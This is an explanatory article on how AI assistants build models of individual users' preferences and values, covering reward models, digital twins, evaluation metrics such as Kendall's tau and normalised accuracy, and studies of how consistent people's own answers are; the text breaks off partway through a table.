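# How accurately AI systems model individual users' values

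## What does it mean for an AI to model one person's values correctly?

A user model is whatever an AI system holds or learns about one person that lets it predict what that person prefers or values. Online shops and music services have long kept simple ones to guess what a customer will buy or play next. Assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, can keep much broader ones. An assistant that reads someone's messages and remembers past conversations can form a picture of the person's work, family, tastes and convictions, and use it when drafting an email, picking a flight or answering a question about whether to take a job.

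Such models are already in everyday use. At first, ChatGPT kept a list of "saved memories" that it added to during conversations, mostly on a strong cue such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process named "dreaming", which curates memories from past chats without such a cue. In June 2026, it began rolling out a version that also updates memories as time passes (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). Depending on the user's plan and region, this memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail.

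Developers have mostly trained language models on pooled preferences rather than one person's. Many raters compare pairs of answers, and developers combine their comparisons to train one reward model, which gives each answer a score meant to reflect how much people prefer it. They then train the language model to earn high scores. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) objects that this serves an "average user" who may match no real person. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the trained model will be direct with everybody. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three.

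Disagreement of this kind is common. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at the five people who had rated the most summaries in a well-known collection of Reddit posts, and found that at least one of them disagreed with the majority on 49% of the pairs of summaries. On the other 51%, all five preferred the same summary, so an individual model had nothing to add. Individual models are therefore more useful where people disagree more, which varies a lot from task to task.

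### From data to action

Suppose Marta, a pharmacist in Leeds, tells her assistant to find "something cheap" to Porto, where her father turns seventy in May. The assistant already has data about her from three earlier flight bookings, an email to her brother complaining about a night in Frankfurt airport, and two years of chats. From this data it has built a user model, in her case a short list of statements: she looks for low fares, dislikes long stopovers, and is close to her father. The search turns up a direct flight for £190 and a £120 flight with a seven-hour stop. Using the list, the assistant predicts a probability of about 75% that she would take the direct flight. It can then act by buying the direct ticket, buying the cheap one she literally asked for, or showing her both.

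Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that covers this whole chain. It takes screenshots of a person's computer and writes plain statements about the person, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. From a wedding invitation on the screen, it inferred that the user was invited to a friend's wedding (confidence 1.0) and might need to buy or rent a suit (0.4). An assistant built on these statements then found Shaikh a place to rent a suit within budget, without being asked.

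Things can go wrong at each step. The Frankfurt email may be in an account that the assistant cannot read. The statement about low fares may be false, or may have been true only when Marta was a student. The assistant can also make a sound prediction but act on it poorly. If it buys a non-refundable ticket on a 75% guess, it takes a one-in-four risk of being wrong that it could have avoided by asking Marta one question.

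### The forms a user model takes

Marta's list of statements is a persona, a description of a person that the system puts in the language model's prompt along with the request. ChatGPT's memory works in roughly this way, and the language model itself stays the same for everyone.

A learned user vector is a list of numbers that the system fits to one person's past behaviour and feeds into a model that all users share. People with similar tastes get similar numbers, so the system can use one user's behaviour to make guesses about another.

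Developers can also tailor a reward model to one person, either by training it on that person's comparisons alone or by training a shared model that takes the user vector as an extra input.

A digital twin is a language model that uses data about one real person, in its prompt or its training, to answer questions as that person would. According to *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), the usual method is to give someone a long survey, pass the transcript to a language model and ask it to predict the answers the researchers held back. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a dataset made for this purpose, and contains over 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions.

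Reward models need a rule that links scores to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options, and the logistic function σ turns the difference between them into a probability. If Marta's reward model gives the direct flight 1.4 and the flight with the stop 0.3, the difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, which is the assistant's 75%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%. Only the difference affects the prediction. Scores of 101.4 and 100.3 would give the same result, so the prediction can't be used to tell whether Marta likes both flights or loathes both.

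In training, the developer uses the formula in reverse, starting from choices Marta has made and adjusting the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If Marta takes the direct flight, the penalty is 0.29 and the scores barely change. If she takes the cheap one, which the model gave a probability of only 25%, the penalty is 1.39 and the scores change much more.

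### Preferences and values

All of this concerns preferences, meaning how a person ranks one option over another in a given case. Values are broader. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz wrote in the early 2000s for the European Social Survey, defines them as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. Schwartz distinguishes ten: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Nearly everyone cares about most of them to some degree. People differ in how they rank them, and the ranking shows when an action serves some values at the expense of others. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

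Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, add beliefs (what a person thinks is true) as a separate category from values (what the person finds important) and preferences (what the person chooses). The distinction matters for prediction. If Marta avoids stopovers because she believes that connections through Frankfurt usually fail, a good article on punctuality could reverse her preference without changing her values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) similarly describes preferences as depending on a person's current understanding of the options, and values as the criteria in a choice that are not merely means to something else.

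A model can get a preference right and the value behind it wrong. Suppose Marta chooses a direct flight, and her assistant concludes that she likes comfort, which Schwartz would class as hedonism. In fact, she wants to arrive in time for dinner with her father. That would be benevolence, or partly conformity, since Schwartz lists honouring one's parents there. Both explanations fit the flight, but the wrong one leads the assistant to propose a hotel with a pool when Marta wants to sleep on the sofa in her father's flat.

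Schwartz gives a similar political example. Someone who picks "protecting freedom of speech" as the country's most important goal is presumably tolerant and open-minded, but could also be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears government control. Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer a person's basic values from specific opinions, and thinks it takes many questions across many domains, after which a clear pattern still may not emerge. Schwartz was warning survey researchers, but the warning applies at least as much to an assistant that has seen three flight bookings.

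### What the model could be right about

A correct model of Marta could match several things, and they do not always agree. She said "something cheap", but in her earlier bookings she paid extra each time to avoid a stop. If she thought it over for an evening, she might decide to fly less and stay longer. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, sorted the possible targets for AI in general. The three most relevant to user models are what a person says, what a person chooses, and what a person would want if rational and informed.

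People's statements about what they want are easy to collect but often incomplete. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out. For this reason, Gabriel distinguishes an instruction from the intention behind it, and adds that intentions can be misinformed too.

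Inferring a person's values from their choices, or "revealed preferences" in economics, avoids the problem of finding the right words. But people choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a click on a link need not benefit the person or reflect what they value. Choices also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen on people who have had few opportunities and have learned to want little, so their choices partly reflect their deprivation. And choices cover only the situations people have faced, which leaves out most emergencies.

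What a person would endorse on reflection sounds like the best target, but it is the hardest to check because no log records it. Somebody has to correct the observed preferences, which requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Gabriel also points out that a person who is fully informed and reasons well could still want to hurt themselves or others. Two further candidates on Gabriel's list, a person's objective interests and what the AI morally ought to do, go beyond modelling the person because they depend on standards from outside the person.

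Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found direct evidence that what people say they value in AI answers diverges from what they choose. They analysed data from 1,396 people who first reported how much seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, mattered to them in an AI's answers, and then rated 29,347 answers. Features the survey hadn't asked about, including length and formatting, correlated with the ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the seven qualities did. Still, participants who put a quality high on their list tended to favour answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on it. That link vanished only when the researchers measured the quality from the text itself, so the results don't show that people don't know what they want. How closely Marta's words match her choices depends partly on how others measure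 the qualities she named.

When developers choose a method, they often also choose which kind of preferences to model, without noticing. As *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) explains, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, targets revealed preferences, while methods that try to remove cognitive biases from the data target informed ones. Two teams with the same records of Marta could therefore build different models of her values, and each could be accurate by its own standard.

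### The case against preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that all preference-based targets are a mistake. Its first objection is that a preference orders two options but leaves out why one is better, so a system that has learned only the ordering has no good way to extend it to options it has never seen. The second concerns choices like that of a person who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to one with material security and no political freedom. The person may have no ranking of the two, but a reward model will produce one anyway, because any two scores are either equal or unequal. Finally, preferences change, and a preference doesn't determine whether an assistant should serve the old one or the new one.

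They propose that a general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to work out and agree on. Suppose Marta asks whether she should leave Leeds and move to Porto to look after her father. A good assistant in their sense would help her see what each choice involves, without computing an answer for her or taking a view on which is best, and would leave her room to change her mind about what matters.

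This overturns less of the preference approach than it may seem, at least for small decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scalar rewards in narrow settings where people readily trade one good against another, such as travel planning, so the approach still works for Marta's flight. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adds that reward functions can encode any desired behaviour, even if they are an awkward format for norms. A standard agreed by society also has a drawback, since it takes part of the judgement about how to help Marta away from her.

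Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, as a task separate from learning how to assist. Their argument mainly concerns what an assistant should do with its model of Marta, but it also requires more of the model itself, which would have to include her reasons and the cases where she has no settled ranking.

### Three sources of mismatch

Whatever the target, a user model can be wrong because it has too little data. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much weight people give to concrete features of an answer, especially its length. But the median participant had held only six conversations, too few to estimate any one person's weights well. Marta's three bookings are also too little data, and one of them may have been a work trip that her employer paid for.

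A second source is misspecification, a wrong assumption in the learning method about how choices arise from values. The Bradley-Terry formula is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(β × expected utility). Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at high β the person almost always picks the better option. Bradley-Terry is the case with two options and β = 1, and raising β to 2 would raise Marta's 75% to 90%. Whatever the value of β, the rule treats mistakes as random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that many human mistakes are systematic, because people react to how an offer is worded, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and misjudge small probabilities. If Marta buys a bad ticket whenever a website warns her that two seats are left, the model will infer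 that she likes bad tickets, and ten more such purchases will strengthen that inference. They also note that choices alone cannot even rule out the absurd hypothesis that a person is trying to get the opposite of what they want.

The remaining source is the person, whose answers vary and whose preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects several decades of evidence for this. People favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate and turn against it when they hear the matching death rate. They express different preferences depending on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Over a lifetime, close relationships tend to become more important to people, while novelty and the approval of peers become less so. Some of these differences are variation around a stable view and others are real change, and a model can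 hardly tell which from a handful of answers.

Kanwal and Tran's main concern is that AI systems contribute to changes in users' values. People often come to value an option more once they have chosen it, particularly when they had no firm view before. If an assistant always lists direct flights first, Marta may come to prefer them, and its predictions about her will then look more accurate than they did at the start.

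## How is the match between a model and a person measured?

Nearly every test of a user model uses the same method as tests of digital twins. Researchers hold back some of a person's answers, have the model predict them, and compare the predictions with the real answers. The same predictions can look excellent on one measure and nearly worthless on another, depending largely on whether the measure gives credit for knowing what people in general would answer.

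### Correct choices and distances

The simplest measure is the share of correct choices:

accuracy = number of correct predictions / number of predictions

*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* tests a language model's predictions of 600 decisions about whether to buy an everyday product at a stated price. The model got about 57% of them right when given a respondent's full survey history, and about 62% when given a short persona drawn from seven relevant questions. Random guessing would get 50%, but that is a weak baseline. If 80% of people turn a product down, predicting "no" for everyone is right 80% of the time.

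The share of correct choices also doesn't reflect how sure the model was. The assistant's 75% for Marta's direct flight counts the same as a 51% or a 99%, although the difference matters a lot when the ticket is non-refundable. On a scale with many possible answers, a near miss counts the same as a large error.

For scales, researchers therefore tend to use the average distance between prediction and answer:

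accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation / range)

Suppose five people rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agree that a direct flight is worth paying extra for. Marta answers 6, and the others answer 4, 5, 5 and 5. A program that predicts 5 for everybody is off by 1 for Marta and for the person who answered 4, so its average error is 0.4. The scale's range is 7 − 1 = 6, so the program scores 1 − 0.4/6, or 93%, without any information about the five people. The two people it gets wrong are the ones who differ from the average, and only they could gain from an individual model.

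The table compares this constant program with two others. The shuffled program has the right set of answers but gives most of them to the wrong people, and the shifted program puts everyone one point too high.

| Program | Predictions | Exactly correct | 1 − (MAD / range) | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 60% | 93% | undefined, usually set to 0 |
| Shuffled | 5, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 20% | 87% | 0 |
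| Shifted | 5, 6, 6, 7, 6 | 0% | 83% | 1 |

Only the shifted program's predictions contain any information about individuals. They match the differences between the five people exactly, and subtracting 1 from each would make them perfect, yet the program comes last on both measures of accuracy. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems in general terms. Shuffling predictions among people preserves the whole distribution, including the average, but destroys all information about individuals. Biased predictions can still keep people in the right order, and a sample of real answers is enough to correct the shared error.

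The distance measure also gives high scores to random answers, which would average 68% in the example. In a Columbia University study by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, random answers scored 63% across 161 outcomes, so a score of 75% is only about a third of the way from random guessing to a perfect match.

An average error can also hide which people a model predicts badly. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave language models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people. The models were more accurate for people who scored near the middle of a trait. For people at the extremes, the models often predicted scores close to the middle, or were accurate at one end of the trait and inaccurate at the other. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama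 3.1, but studies of any model should report the error separately for people with low, middling and high scores.

### Getting the order right

With values, the order is often what matters. Kendall's τ compares two rankings one pair at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same member higher, and discordant if they disagree. With n things to rank, n_c concordant pairs and n_d discordant ones,

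τ = (n_c − n_d) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Say Marta ranks benevolence first, then security, self-direction and hedonism, while her assistant's ranking is benevolence, hedonism, security, self-direction. Four of the six pairs of values are in the same order in both rankings. The other two, hedonism with security and hedonism with self-direction, are reversed, so τ = (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. People often give two values the same score, and a variant called τ-b allows for such ties. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the formula for τ-b, which replaces the denominator with √((n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂)), where n₀ is the total number of pairs and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking.

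τ does not measure how far apart the values are. Marta might put her father slightly or very far ahead of her own comfort, and the ranking would be the same. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) raises this problem for Spearman's correlation, another measure based on ranks, and adds Jensen-Shannon divergence. This compares the share of the total weight that each value gets, and is zero only when all the shares match.

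A model can also get a high τ by knowing what people in general value. If most people rank benevolence above hedonism, the typical person's ranking will get a fair score for Marta too. *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (2025) avoids this problem by ranking users instead of products. It ranks several users by how much they liked the same product, adjusting for how generously each of them rates, and computes τ between the true and predicted rankings. Knowing that the product is good doesn't help predict the ranking, because all the users are rating the same product.

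### Two correlations that are easy to confuse

The usual (Pearson) correlation between answers x and predictions y is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Researchers use this formula in two directions, and papers don't always make the direction obvious.

One way is to correlate a model's predictions with one person's answers across questions. A model can get a high correlation without knowing anything specific to that person, because some questions get high answers from nearly everybody. Most people agree strongly that their family's safety matters, for example, and far fewer agree that they would like to be famous. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested how well other people's average answers predict each person's answers in the Columbia study. The mean correlation was 0.415, compared with 0.350 for a language model given a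 long record of that person's earlier survey answers.

The other way is to take a single question and correlate predictions with answers across people, which shows whether the people who gave higher answers were also predicted to give higher ones. A model that predicts the same number for everyone gets no credit on this measure. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, computed both correlations on the same predictions, for several language models and the people in *Twin-2K-500*. The correlations across questions were medium to large. Most of the correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no higher than random predictions could produce.

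To judge whether a model can tell people apart, most readers will probably want the correlation across people, but this measure also has gaps.

Correlation across people doesn't measure whether predictions have the right level or spread. If two people answer 2 and 4, predictions of 3 and 5 score as well as exact ones, and so do predictions of 3.9 and 4.1. Computing it also requires many people's answers to the same question, so a company with many users can do it, but Marta's records alone aren't enough.

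### Normalised accuracy

People don't always repeat their own answers, so it seems unfair to expect a model to match every one. Normalised accuracy makes an allowance for this:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy / person's retest agreement

In the shopping test, respondents gave the same answer in both survey waves 85% of the time. Dividing by 0.85 raises the model's score from 57% to 67%, the short persona's from 62% to 73%, and a coin flip's from 50% to 59%.

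Dividing by people's retest accuracy raises every score, including the scores of predictors that know nothing about the person. A high normalised score can therefore be misleading, as Ahn and colleagues show by reconstructing the original evaluation of *Twin-2K-500*. The language model's accuracy was 72.65% and people's retest accuracy was 81.63%, which gives a normalised accuracy of 89%. Predicting the average answer to each question scored higher, at 75.56%, or 92.6% after normalising.

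A more informative figure would show where the model falls between a baseline and the retest:

(model − baseline) / (retest − baseline)

This score is 0 for a model as accurate as the baseline and 1 for a model as accurate as the person's own retest. With the item mean as the baseline, the *Twin-2K-500* figures give (72.65 − 75.56) / (81.63 − 75.56), or about −0.48.

### What to compare a score with

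Random answers are the easiest baseline to beat, and they mainly show how generous the measure is. The item mean, which is people's average answer to a question, is much harder to beat because it captures what people have in common. The 2026 revision of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports both baselines for personality traits on a 1–5 scale. Random answers were off by 0.95 on average and the sample mean by 0.65, while people's own answers differed by 0.30 when they were retested. The sample mean therefore closes nearly half of the gap between random answers and the retest without any knowledge of the individual.

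A demographics-only baseline predicts a person's answers from facts such as age, sex, education and political party. Comparing a model with this baseline shows whether it captures anything about Marta beyond what is typical of women of her age and profession. In Park and colleagues' test, a language model given only demographic facts was off by 0.65, the same as the sample mean. In the Columbia study, demographics alone gave an accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.8% for a full record of more than 500 answers. Running the language model with no personal information is also useful, because it has already learned from its training data how people tend to answer.

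Researchers often leave these comparisons out. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models to stand in for people. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six reported an item-mean baseline.

### Splitting an answer into its parts

To find out what the models were missing, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into parts. For Marta's 6, the parts might be:

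6 = 5 (item mean) + 0.2 (person signal) + 1.1 (person-by-item signal) − 0.3 (noise)

Everything after the item mean is her deviation. The person signal is her tendency to answer a little higher than other people on all questions. The person-by-item signal is her particular dislike of stopovers, and the noise is whatever would change if she answered again next month.

They first subtracted each question's average human answer from both the real answers and the predictions, then squared the correlation between the two sets of deviations across all person-question pairs. The result, de-meaned R², is the share of the variance in people's deviations that the predictions explain. They did this for four datasets: the Columbia study, *Twin-2K-500*, SocSci210 (a collection of social science experiments), and four questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES).

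| Dataset | Language model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia study | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.44% |
| *Twin-2K-500* | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.28% |
| ANES | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.77% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.83% |

The datasets define accuracy differently, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful. In all four, the item mean beat the language model.

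In one respect, this comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage. The item mean comes from other people's answers to the same question. The models didn't have those answers, and nobody has them for a new question, so the models had to estimate the average answer as well as the individual's. In the Columbia study, their estimates of the average were off by about 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. A model can therefore do worse than the item mean even if its predictions contain some information about individuals, and the Columbia predictions did contain some. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned them to other participants 10,000 times, de-meaned R² never rose above 0.036%, compared with 4.44% for the correct pairing.

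Noise explains only part of the low R². In *Twin-2K-500*, participants answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Across 49 questions and 2,057 people, 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable and 38.8% was noise. No model can predict the noise, so the most any model could explain is 61.2%. The language model's 5.28% is about 9% of that maximum.

The stable part consists of 6.4 points of person signal and 54.8 points of person-by-item signal. The language model recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. Predicting from a participant's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, so much of it is predictable with the right data.

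The person-by-item signal would include much of what Schwartz means by a person's value priorities, not only small quirks like those in Ahn and colleagues' example of someone who likes jazz but dislikes cilantro. If Marta cares more than most people about security, she will answer above average on questions about insurance and savings, and below average on questions about taking risks. These deviations largely cancel out when averaged over all questions, so they end up in the person-by-item signal.

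### Why richer personas helped so little

A fuller description of the person improved the predictions. In the Columbia study, de-meaned R² was 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full survey record. Even with the full record, the predictions recovered only an estimated 9% of the person-by-item signal. Other models and fine-tuning also left most of it unrecovered.

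One explanation is that the personas lack the relevant facts. A record of Marta's personality, income and reasoning skills may contain nothing about airports. The other is that the language model fails to use relevant facts that are in the personas. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to the same records. It reached a de-meaned R² of 9.00% in the Columbia study and 15.35% in *Twin-2K-500*, two to three times the language model's figures. The regression had the advantage of being trained on other participants' records and their answers to the target question. Still, the records must contain at least that much information about the person, so missing facts can't be the whole explanation.

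### Survey questions and values

The figure of a tenth averages results from very different kinds of question. Ten of the 49 questions in *Twin-2K-500* asked whether participants supported particular policies, and the language model recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of person-by-item signal on these, or about a quarter. Another ten asked participants to estimate how much of the public supported the same policies, and the model recovered 1.5 of 33.9 points. On the remaining 29, many of them from psychology experiments, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points, or less than 1%. People differed from one another in stable ways on all three sets.

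The result was probably better on policies because the personas included each person's political party and ideology. The ANES results, from the much older GPT-3, have a similar pattern. GPT-3 explained 21% of the variance in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 0.05% in patriotism, arguably the closest of the four questions to a value. An assistant might therefore predict Marta's views on taxation fairly well but be unable to predict how she feels about a night in Frankfurt airport.

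Few of the questions in these datasets ask about values directly, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well a model could capture them. Yun and colleagues measured values directly. Twenty people chatted with an AI companion over several weeks and filled in a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. A language model then answered the same questionnaire using only the chats, so the two sets of answers could be compared value by value. The researchers also showed each participant two unlabelled value charts, one based on the participant's own answers and one on the model's, and 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own. The group was small, young and recruited through personal contacts, but the blind choice, unlike the other measures, lets the person decide which errors matter.

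## How consistent are the people being modelled?

Suppose Marta's assistant asks her twice, a few weeks apart, to choose between the same two flights, and she picks a different one each time. A model that predicts the same flight both times will be wrong once. People's inconsistency therefore limits how accurate any user model can appear in a test.

### The noise ceiling

Say Marta has a stable preference for the direct flight, but on each occasion she picks the other one with probability e, because of a passing mood or a careless click. Her two answers agree if both match her preference, which has probability (1 − e)², or if both depart from it, which has probability e². So

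retest agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

A perfect model would predict the direct flight every time, and would be right whenever Marta answered in line with her preference. Its accuracy is the noise ceiling:

noise ceiling = 1 − e = (1 + √(2 × retest agreement − 1)) / 2

If retest agreement is 68%, e is 0.2 (because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68) and the ceiling is 80%. The ceiling is higher than retest agreement because a retest compares two noisy answers, while a test of a model compares one noisy answer with a prediction that may contain no noise.

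Normalised accuracy divides a model's accuracy by people's retest agreement, so it overstates the model's success. If people's answers to two-option questions match their underlying preferences 80% of the time, with independent errors, their retest agreement is 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). A model that always identified the underlying preference would match 80% of answers and score 118% (80/68). A model that matched 68% of answers would score 100%, although by the same calculation it would be right about the underlying preference only 80% of the time.

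The 68% comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two AI answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one of the answers drew on their personal memories. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases. Agreement was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The table applies the formula to these results and to the shopping test from the previous section.

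| Retest | Agreement | e | Noise ceiling | Normalised accuracy of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers, slight preferences | 59% | 0.29 | 71% | 121% |
| AI answers, all | 68% | 0.20 | 80% | 118% |
| AI answers, strong preferences | 74% | 0.15 | 85% | 114% |
| Shopping decisions | 85% | 0.08 | 92% | 108% |

Because agreement on slight preferences was low, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences, where it was right 72.8% of the time. This accuracy is 99% of retest agreement but only 86% of the ceiling.

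Ten people are too few to estimate any of these ceilings precisely. Even if the 75 judgements were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the overall agreement would run from about 57% to 79%, which would put the ceiling between 69% and 88%. Participants could also answer "about the same", and someone who switched to that from "slightly better" counted as disagreeing with themselves, though they had hardly changed their view.

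The formula also assumes that the preference stays the same between sessions, that departures from it are independent, and that e is the same for every person and question. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, agreement goes up and the formula gives too high a ceiling. The ceiling is also too high if e varies. For example, if people were certain about 36% of the questions and chose at random between two answers on the other 64%, they would agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64/2). The true ceiling would also be 68%, because nobody can predict a random choice between two answers more than half the time. As long as preferences are stable and departures independent, the true ceiling lies between retest agreement and the formula's value, so dividing a model's accuracy by retest agreement gives too high a score unless every answer is either certain or random.

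Inconsistency also limits how well ratings on a scale can be predicted. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how authentic images seem to people, uses the standard result from test theory that the highest possible correlation with a set of noisy scores is the square root of their reliability. If two rounds of the same ratings correlate at 0.36, the best possible predictions would correlate with either round at 0.6.

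### Repeated decisions about kidneys

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger retest on a weightier question. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, years of life gained and past violent crimes. There were five sessions, about two days apart, each with 60 comparisons. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five.

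On average, participants departed from their own most common answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. These percentages estimate e directly, so they imply ceilings of 80–94%, and two answers from the same person would agree about 68–89% of the time. The true values of e are probably somewhat higher, because each person's most common answer is calculated from the same few answers it is compared with. For example, someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would match their own most common answer about 66% of the time, so their e would appear to be 0.34 instead of 0.5.

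Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session's 60 answers and had each person's models predict 10,000 random comparisons. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then split participants at the median for answer stability and for model stability. On both measures, 153 people were unstable and 147 were stable. Neural networks trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group.

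That gap need not mean that the networks learned unstable people's preferences badly. If e were 0.2 in one group and 0.05 in the other, even perfect models would differ by 15 points between the groups. The change in error over time is harder to attribute to noise, because constant noise produces constant error. Keswani and colleagues trained networks on one session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, error grew with the number of comparisons since training in three of four cases, and the fourth just missed statistical significance. The regressions imply a rise of less than ten points, but the study lasted little more than a week for most participants.

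An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), had fewer people but more sessions. It used two surveys with up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 19 people analysed in one and 52 in the other. On comparisons where nearly everyone agreed which patient should get the kidney, about 99% of a participant's answers matched their most common one. On the three controversial comparisons in the larger survey, the figure was 86–88%. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six repeated comparisons.

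On one controversial comparison, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it, so haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. Answers were least stable when a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the person's choices gave the two patients similar scores, so most of the instability came from close calls. This is a problem for anyone building a user model, because close calls are the best evidence of how a person trades one consideration against another but also the least reliable. Boerstler and colleagues add that some participants may have been indifferent between two similar patients. An indifferent person can pick either one without changing how they decide.

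They also fitted models to single sessions. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of different people agreed on 73–75%. The real difference between agreeing with oneself and agreeing with a stranger is probably larger than this. Most of the 20 points of disagreement between models of the same person come from fitting each model to only 60 answers. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed set of rules without error, the session models still agreed on only 88–89%. The models of different people were also less noisy, because they were fitted to all of each person's sessions.

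The low ceilings on accuracy in hard cases don't apply to easy ones. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) trained models on individual participants' answers to the same group's kidney surveys, and the models predicted 89–92% of the held-out answers. Most of the comparisons were random, and in many of them one patient would have been the clear choice. Giving a model of the whole group a measure of how stable each participant's answers were changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point in either direction, so knowing that someone wavers did little to help predict which patient they would choose.

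### Why answers change

An answer can change because of noise, because the person had no settled preference and formed one while answering, or because they changed their mind. A developer should respond differently to each. Averaging many answers reduces noise. If the person formed a preference while answering, the developer needs to look at how the question influenced it. If the person changed their mind, the old answers are out of date, and averaging them in makes the model worse.

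A long series of answers can help tell these apart. If Marta picks the direct flight in January, February, April and June and the cheap one in March and May, she probably has a stable preference and some noise. If she picks the direct flight three times and then the cheap one three times, she has probably changed her mind. If she picks the cheap flight whenever the website shows the price first, and the direct one whenever it shows the journey time first, the page is partly shaping her preference.

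In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in PRISM, an existing dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training on pooled ratings described earlier.) They found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical answer more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and they sorted these cases by likely cause.

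| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real opinion | 25 | A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 |
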